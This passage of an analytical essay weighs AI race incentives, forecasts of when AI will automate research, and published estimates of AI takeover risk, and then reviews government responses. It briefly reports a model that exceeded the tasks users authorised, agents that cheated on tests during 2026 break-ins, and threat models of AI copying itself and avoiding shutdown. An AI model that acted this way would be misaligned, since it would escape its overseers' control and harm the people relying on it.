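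Vinge's objection to built-in rules also applies here. Customers pay more for an agent that needs no supervision, so the temptation to go further would be strongest at the line Aguirre draws. The historical cases show that people can hold back a useful technology, but none of them combined immediate profit, military value and a product that improved every few months, so AI would be among the hardest to restrain.

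### Does usefulness also reward control?

The first premise is about advances that somebody controls. An AI system that ignores instructions is of little use to its owner, so the pursuit of profit should also lead to better control. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion of the race model on the forum LessWrong, suggested that teams may have to be safe in some respects to be effective. GPT-6.1 Astra fits this idea. The model reportedly had trouble staying within the tasks users authorised, so shelving it may have protected OpenAI's business as well as the public.

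A small change to the race model shows roughly how much this could help. Suppose customers insist on reliability, so that the first 0.3 of safety does not slow a team down. The leader, still 0.2 ahead, can then raise its safety level to almost 0.5 without giving the follower any chance of overtaking it. The chance of disaster falls from 60 percent to about 50 percent. The improvement is small because the leader was already taking the precautions that customers now demand.

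Customers also reward only the control they can see. They will soon abandon an agent that wipes databases, but they cannot tell whether an agent that has worked perfectly for two years would still follow instructions if it ran a power grid. Much of an agent's value comes from not having to check its work, so a better product may leave people less practised at catching its mistakes.

Amodei thinks competition for staff also rewards caution. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, which then usually take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for a company in the lead, which also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that rivals copy Anthropic's race to superintelligence along with its safety practices, and that those practices are still far from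 adequate. Recruitment probably spreads good habits, but there is no reason to expect them to spread as fast as the models improve.

Aguirre challenges the first premise more directly, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI would absorb power instead of granting it, so the winner of the race would gain nothing. If developers were sure of this, they would have a self-interested reason to stop. The usefulness argument therefore cannot explain why a company would knowingly build a system it could not control. It must also assume that developers will misjudge where their control ends.

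This assumption is easy to accept because the most optimistic company decides how far the race goes. Suppose five companies estimate how many more generations of AI they could safely build, and their answers are two, three, four, five and six. If the right answer is four, their average is correct. But if each company acts on its own estimate, the one that answered six will still build two generations too many, and the others may follow it for fear of falling behind.

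## Forecasts of when AI will surpass people

A company that wants to stop while it still has control needs some idea of how soon its models will become too capable for it to control. Published forecasts of when AI will surpass people range from 2027 to the twenty-second century. Part of this range reflects real disagreement, but much of it exists because forecasters are predicting different events.

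### What the dates refer to

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, defines its milestones more carefully than most:

| Milestone | When AI reaches it |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. |
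| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best people at virtually all of these tasks. |

Top-Expert-Dominating AI is roughly what others call human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). The definitions of the coder and the researcher compare a company that has only AI with one that has only people. A company could therefore pass both milestones and still keep its human staff if people and AI did better together than either did alone.

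*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other events that people forecast, including AI's effects on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and a visible takeover. One person might expect an automated AI researcher in 2028, superintelligence in 2030 and robots that build most houses in 2045. If three newspapers each quoted one of these dates, their readers would think the experts disagreed.

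Headlines add to the confusion about when experts expect superintelligence. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that experts think it may arrive as soon as next year. A forecaster could agree with that while giving 2027 a 10 percent chance and considering 2035 more likely.

Many forecasts are conditional. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume developers go as fast as is technically feasible. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work this year, so the real dates could be later even if the forecasts are sound.

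### Extending the trend in task length

The simplest way to forecast AI is to find a measure that has risen steadily and extend the line. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR gives people and AI models the same large set of tasks, mostly in software, and scores each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of one hour can do about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may need only minutes for each. Most jobs include work unlike METR's tasks, so this does not mean that the model can do half of anyone's job.

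In January, METR (2026) calculated that time horizons had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days since 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months.

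A working week is about 40 hours, and three months of full-time work is about 520. The horizon would have to grow 13-fold to get from one to the other, which takes log₂ 13, or 3.7, doublings. At 3.6 months each, these take about 13 months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the trend reaches three-month projects in about October 2027. The same calculation gives these dates for longer projects and slower trends:

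| Length of project | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months (the rate since 2023) | Every 6.5 months (the whole record) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | Late 2027 | Early 2028 | Autumn 2028 |
| Six months | Early 2028 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| One year | Mid-2028 | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2029 |

In a similar projection, Chan and colleagues take the horizon to have doubled about every three months since 2024, and tentatively conclude that AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. "Automate" here means succeeding half the time, which is a lower standard than the word usually implies.

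Errors in the starting point matter less to these forecasts than errors in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could make a model's horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. This is 1.2 doublings, which would move the dates in the 3.6-month column by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the reanalysis. The true doubling time could still be different if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

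The estimates for the strongest models are also very uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval was that wide because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy," according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

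A straight line on METR's chart also implies that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while above 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily with length. Models therefore needed much less improvement for the early rise from 3 minutes to 30 than for the rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

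The November update included tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trend is therefore good evidence about work that a computer can check, but much weaker evidence about choosing what to research, which an automated researcher would have to do well.

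### "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story, on April 3, 2025. They drew on trends, wargames and experts' comments, and wrote it one period at a time, each following from the last. In the story, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, they get good enough at coding in 2027 to speed up AI research and cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI passes the human level in the middle of the year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down.

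Many readers thought *AI 2027* predicted all this by 2027. A note added later explained that 2027 had been its authors' most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 10 percent each to 2029 and 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Lifland said that the scenario's timing had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. He also acknowledged that adding detail makes a story less likely to come true, but he thought it worth doing because specific claims are more useful.

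Specific claims are also easier to check. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were unfolding at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

| Prediction for 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI automates much of coding early in the year. | Largely right |
| Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones. | About seven months behind |
| China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority. | No sign of it by August |
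| The leading developer protects itself against criminal hackers and disloyal staff. | Not achieved, if the threats include AI agents |
| The public pays much more attention to AI. | The largest numerical error, since the chosen survey showed no increase |
| AI speeds up AI research by a given amount. | Behind schedule in August, perhaps five months ahead in November |

The authors graded their own predictions, but they were fairly hard on themselves. Their worst misses were about politics and public opinion, and their technical predictions did better. That is a respectable record for a story written 16 months earlier, although its most dramatic events were not due until 2027.

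### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

By the end of 2025, the same group had become more cautious. Its new model of AI progress, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced in December, put full coding automation about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. A large part of the change came from expecting less help from AI before coding was fully automated. In 2026 the dates moved back again:

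| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two reasons why the spring revision brought the date forward. New models' measured time horizons had kept to the faster trend, so both forecasters assumed shorter doubling times. Kokotajlo also judged that full coding automation would need a time horizon of one year rather than three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

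In August the group added a method that does not need a time horizon. It starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo guessed that the uplift was 2, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in spring 2028. Starting from an uplift of 4, which Anthropic's staff had reported, the date is autumn 2027. Starting from 1.04, roughly the lowest uplift that Kokotajlo considered plausible, it is spring 2030.

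A third method extrapolated the leading company's revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. The agreement made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. It is only weak support, because the same three people chose the inputs for every method and all the methods relied on the same recent burst of progress. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift calculation before he set his own inputs for it.

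The largest revision came on November 10, five days after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given such a speedup less than a 4 percent chance of occurring by November. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

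Lifland and colleagues' simpler extrapolations put the researcher's arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the model runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. This is a risky way to correct a model that has just failed, because runs that reproduce a result to which the model gave a very low probability will tend to have extreme inputs, while the real fault may be in the model's design. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later. They have investigated why their model was wrong but have not reached a firm conclusion.

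The November revision also depends heavily on METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of it, AI's contribution was below 1.5, and the surprise was much smaller.

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks much of this revision should have come months earlier, when OpenAI and Anthropic described their internal progress. If new evidence keeps moving a forecast in the same direction, the forecaster is probably underreacting to it.

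Individual forecasters, however, have erred in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* of having seen fairly good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. The models did not reach it, and progress that year was only about 50 percent faster than the historical rate. Cotra (2026) reports forecasting too little progress in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March the forecast looked much too low, and by November the best models were at about 40 hours, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

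METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a later date with fewer inputs, 8 compared with the AI Futures Model's 33. One of those 33, which sets how much faster than exponentially time horizons grow, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model dates from February, before most of this year's evidence, but it is still a valid criticism that the AI Futures Model's forecast depends so much on one uncertain input.

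### Surveys and forecasting platforms

In October 2023 Katja Grace's group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A survey a year earlier had put the date for that 50 percent chance at 2060.

The 2023 survey also had a question about every occupation instead of every task, and the forecast for that was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the 69-year difference is hard to defend. It suggests that many respondents had no firm view and that the wording strongly influenced their answers.

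The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of several hundred experts. In its first results, from November 2025, the panel gave an average chance of about 23 percent to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The scenario also includes other demanding achievements, such as AI writing prize-worthy novels, so the figure is not a forecast of automated AI research alone.

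Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has a well-known question about when the first general AI system will arrive. The median forecast was decades away in 2020 and about 2031 at the end of 2024. To count, a system must be able to direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car, among other things. An AI that could replace every researcher at OpenAI would therefore not count if it couldn't control a robot well enough to build the car.

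These answers all came before the accelerations and pauses of 2026, so they are mainly useful as history. They show that the people who build AI and a small group of worried forecasters repeatedly came to expect AI to surpass people sooner than they had predicted a few years earlier.

### Company targets

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Gentle Light, a news site, reports that Sam Altman called this an internal goal and said the company might miss it. The date should not count as a neutral prediction, because OpenAI can make success more likely by moving staff and chips to the project, but also benefits from an ambitious date that helps attract recruits and investors.

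The company also decides what counts as success. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met an earlier goal, an "automated research intern". According to its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours. An intern who failed more than half of such tasks would need a lot of supervision. A future "automated researcher" might likewise fall well short of the AI Futures Project's definition.

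Insiders' beliefs are still some evidence of when AI will surpass people. When *AI 2027* came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The AI Futures Project points out that if nobody at the companies expected full coding automation by 2029, this would be a good reason to doubt it. Some people there do expect it, which is modest evidence that it will happen by then.

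### The case for longer timelines

Sceptics can accept AI's test results and still doubt that an automated researcher is close. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares test-based projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google. By September 2026, the test trend implied that the best models would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. In the companies' records of real work, the figure was about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Some of this gap arises because the trend refers to stronger models than the companies were using. After Naam adjusted for this difference, the tests still overstated the task length 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

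In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. Such weaknesses could limit the speed of research, as could a shortage of chips for experiments or Ord's generation time.

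Naam's comparison has weaknesses. The 80 percent standard is hard to meet in real work because some requests are impossible or badly explained. If a quarter were, no agent could reach 80 percent, even on very short tasks. Staff may also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide progress. Anthropic, which may be ahead, has not published comparable data. The AI Futures Project also mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research judgement, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

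If AI improved at the same rate on tests and in real work, a 33-fold gap between the two would only delay the forecast dates by five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. Four months is a short period for such a conclusion, and OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23 percent between March and October.

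The same calculation can be run from the sceptics' starting point. Suppose that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents could do half of the real tasks that take a person three hours, which is slightly generous. Three-month projects would then be 7.4 doublings away. Agents would reach them in early 2029 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, in late 2030 if it doubled every 6.5 months, as it has over METR's whole record, and in early 2034 if it doubled only once a year, which is slower than any rate METR has reported. The case for longer timelines is a good reason to doubt 2027, but it gives little support to the 2023 survey's date of 2047 unless progress on real work nearly stops.

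## How likely a takeover is, and which estimates deserve weight

People often act on a forecast without believing it. Office workers leave the building when the fire alarm rings, although hardly any of them expect a fire, and a government may likewise prepare for an AI takeover that its ministers think unlikely. A forecast that persuades governments to act may still be badly wrong. Deciding what to believe is harder than deciding whether to prepare, because published estimates of the chance that AI will take over or wipe out humanity range from a fraction of 1 percent to near certainty.

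### Christiano's forecasts

Paul Christiano has given some of the most alarming figures for the near future. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals with nobody able to stop them. In November 2026 he told Patel that the risk of this within a year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He thought it would be significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if they did not slow down.

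News reports added a figure of nearly 50 percent over three years, which Christiano gave in the Hinton Lectures a week before the interview came out. Wells quotes him calling a takeover in that period "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) instead makes the figure conditional on AI companies failing to take proactive steps. These conditions differ because a company could take proactive steps, such as hiring hundreds of safety researchers, and still train at full speed. Under Wells's version, the estimate would still apply. Christiano hopes that governments will slow development, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even if they do.

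A steady risk of 10 percent a year would add up to only 27 percent over three years, and reaching 50 percent would take about 21 percent a year. The one-year and three-year figures are still consistent, because Christiano expects much of the risk to come after the first year, and the 50 percent figure assumes full speed, which his 10 percent figure does not.

Wells's headline, that AI will probably kill most of us, goes further than the remarks he quotes. Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely cause can still be fairly unlikely. Heart disease is the leading cause of death in the United States and accounts for only about one death in five.

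### Different events behind the numbers

Other well-known estimates are for different events. Scher and colleagues quote figures from Dario Amodei and deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by 11 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) relays a BBC report about Evan Hubinger. The last three rows below are group medians. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good records in forecasting contests, and their figure comes from a 2022 tournament.

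| Who | What would have to happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | "Doom", without a definition | No date | More than 95% |
| Amodei | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | No date | 10–25% |
| Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | No date | 20% |
| Hinton, 2024 | Human extinction | Within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI "could kill all humans" | Within ten years | More than 10% |
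| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Experts on AI, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | 0.38% |

Someone who expected machines to take over and keep everybody comfortable could answer 90 percent to the researchers' question and zero to the superforecasters'.

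Lists like this also lose information. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Christiano's estimate as 46 percent, but in a 2023 essay that was his probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, by any means, within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. Hinton is listed at 10 to 20 percent on one list and at 50 percent in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He has said that he would put the risk above 50 percent based on his own view of the arguments, but that he lowers it because other experts are less worried. He gave no number at the Hinton Lectures. Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, reports that he said superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and compared human supervision of it to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

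MIRI's forecast of extinction assumes that somebody builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. A person who put the risk of extinction in that case at 95 percent, but saw only a 50 percent chance that anyone would build superintelligence, would put the overall risk at about 48 percent.

A single median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. The 5 percent median comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90 percent of the 1,321 answers to this question ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The mean was 16.2 percent.

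Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. This agreement deserves very little weight, because the models were probably trained on the same published polls. About 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

The choice of respondents matters as much as the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked a nearly identical question before it began, gave a median answer of around 50 percent. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are presumably more worried than most.

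### The newest expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has more recent figures, from May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 percent of all people within five years. Their estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

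| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are much lower than Christiano's, and the difference in definitions explains only part of the gap. If half of all takeovers killed a tenth of humanity, his 10 percent estimate for one year would become 5 percent, still five times the experts' figure for the whole period to 2030 under rapid progress. Timing may explain some of the rest, since the experts answered before the Hugging Face break-in and METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled.

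The institute did not give the superforecasters' answer to this question, but it did for a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster thought this 70 percent likely, compared with 62 percent for the experts and 35 percent for the public. Superforecasters therefore think AI will probably do serious harm, but they doubt that the harm will become enormous.

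### What happened when the two sides argued

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other about several dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds and that the two groups disagreed most about AI.

The following spring the organisers tried again, this time on AI risk alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to each other. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12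 percent. Many participants said that the discussions had not caused their changes.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain their disagreement. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. They differed over what would happen next. The median date for AI to replace people as the main force deciding the future was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

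The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They also expected that killing every human would remain hard and that society would respond to danger. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after people arrived on most continents. Both starting points are reasonable, and data offers no obvious way to decide between them. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted for predicting the future. Carlsmith's estimate of about 5 percent, which he later raised to more than 10 percent, comes from an argument of this kind.

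The groups nearly agreed when the question covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. The worried participants gave 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent. Much of the dispute is therefore about speed, and a sceptic who came to expect an intelligence explosion might have little reason to keep an estimate of 0.12 percent.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but even this was expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. By that standard, the break-ins of 2026 should have raised their estimates, although cheating on a test is still far short of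 being able to prevent anyone from shutting the agent down.

### Five tests of an estimate

An estimate deserves more weight if the forecaster defines the event clearly enough that people could later agree whether it had happened, and explains the reasoning behind the number. It also helps if the forecaster has a record of accurate predictions on similar questions and has disclosed any interest in the answer. The number should stay roughly the same when the question is reworded.

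| Test | Christiano: takeover within a year, 10% | AI researchers, 2023: extinction or disempowerment, 5% | Superforecasters, 2022: extinction by 2100, 0.38% | Experts, 2026: AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100, 10% if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined event | Partly; a hidden takeover could be hard to recognise | Weak; it mixes two outcomes and has no date | Strong | Strong, though judging what AI caused could be hard |
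| Visible reasoning | Strong; three lectures and a long interview | Weak; mostly bare numbers | Fair; written explanations | Fair; written explanations |
| Track record | Mixed, with no systematic score | None for the group on catastrophes | Scored; poor on AI progress | Too early to score |
| Disclosed interests | Strong; his OpenAI role is public | Fair; the funding is known, individual interests are not | Fair; little obvious stake | Fair; some experts may work in the industry |
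| Stable wording | Untested | Fair; medians of 5 to 10% | Doubtful; see below | Untested |

None of the four estimates passes every test. Christiano explains his best, but the numbers in his forecast are hard to check, and defending an estimate at length does not make it accurate. The experts' question is clearer, but few people could confidently predict what the world will be like 70 years after AI matches the best humans.

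Forecasters' track records help somewhat in deciding which estimates deserve weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament. In July 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6 percent. In 2022 Christiano had put the chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025 below 8 percent, while Yudkowsky had put it above 16 percent. Yudkowsky came closest, although he too thought it unlikely, and success in forecasting one mathematics contest is weak evidence that someone can forecast an AI takeover.

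Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the typical member of each group did no better than a simple extrapolation of existing trends. The more accurate forecasters did not share any particular view about existential risk. People who are good at forecasting next year's test scores may have no special insight into whether a superintelligence would seek power. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group in which three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The group's median forecasts on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate, which makes its members more credible on how fast AI improves but not necessarily on what AI will do.

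Still, the superforecasters' record weakens their own estimate of extinction risk. They gave only a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed. Forecasters who expect AI to improve slowly have one more reason to think extinction by 2100 unlikely, and so far AI has improved much faster than the superforecasters expected.

Forecasters' interests are harder to weigh. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, though he was speaking as a private citizen. He wants a pause in algorithmic work that could last six to 12 months. Such a pause would be expensive, which makes it less likely that he is making frightening claims to advertise how powerful AI is. People who have spent their careers on AI risk have a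 different bias, since they would like their work to have mattered.

Critics have made a similar complaint about AI Impacts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey frames its questions, and reports the view that speculation about extinction distracts from present harms such as discrimination and lost privacy. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the survey invitations did not mention risk, and that 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. This is a good answer to the charge that worried researchers inflated the result, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the question.

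Three random groups each answered a different version of the survey question. The median estimate was 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances, and it was the same when the question added "within the next 100 years". The median was 10 percent when the cause was people's inability to control AI. That event is a narrower case of the first and cannot be more likely, so the difference must come from the wording or from chance.

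Researchers found a much larger effect in a study connected with the 2022 tournament. When they asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5 percent. They asked others to answer in the form "1 in X", after giving examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and the median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents made the same mistake, because someone who means one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1 percent than 5. It also correctly points out that nobody knows which of the two answers is better. But if the format and examples can change the answer this much, members of the public probably don't have much of an opinion to measure.

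### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but nobody has a record of earlier AI takeovers or a tested theory of when they happen. They therefore regard a figure such as 10 percent as an intuition expressed as a number.

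AI Impacts accepts that its survey respondents are probably not reliable forecasters, but it gives two reasons to ask them anyway. First, the survey disproved the earlier claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. Second, governments have to guess at the risk, even if nobody writes down a number. If they let companies build superintelligence without restrictions, they are betting that the risk is low.

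A rough estimate is often enough to make a decision. Suppose that a takeover would cost the world $100 trillion, and that a programme of audits would reduce the chance of one by a tenth. The audits would be worth $12 billion to the sceptics in the 2023 study, who put the risk at 0.12 percent, and $2 trillion to the worried group, who put it at 20 percent. Both groups should support the programme if it cost $10 billion, but only the worried group should if it cost $1 trillion, perhaps because it delayed useful products for years.

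The two groups can therefore agree on cheap precautions without settling their argument, but they need better estimates before they can agree on expensive ones. The same arithmetic is dangerous when the supposed loss is unlimited, because it justifies almost any expense, however small the probability. It also has to include the harm caused by waiting, such as medicines that arrive too late.

Researchers' policy views are also an unreliable guide to how likely they think a takeover is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A researcher could hold that view while putting the risk at 50 percent, or at only 2 percent if they are strongly risk-averse.

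### What governments have done

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would be an international agreement on principles covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks, and he has indicated that it should come before a British law on AI.

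The American government has set nearer deadlines. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement September's voluntary White House accord.

The US government had already imposed a restriction in June, when it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The measure was an export control, so it was probably meant more to limit who could use the models than to stop them from escaping human control. The expert panel had just given a 50 percent chance that a major government would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order did not count because the models had already been released.

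None of this makes Christiano's 10 percent more likely to be right. Governments respond to voters, rivals and frightening news as well as to probabilities, and officials may have relied on the same few forecasters whose estimates are in question. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, while before 2020 most governments did too little in response to pandemic warnings that proved correct. The audits may eventually provide better evidence than another survey, if auditors can examine the most capable models before release and publish what they find.
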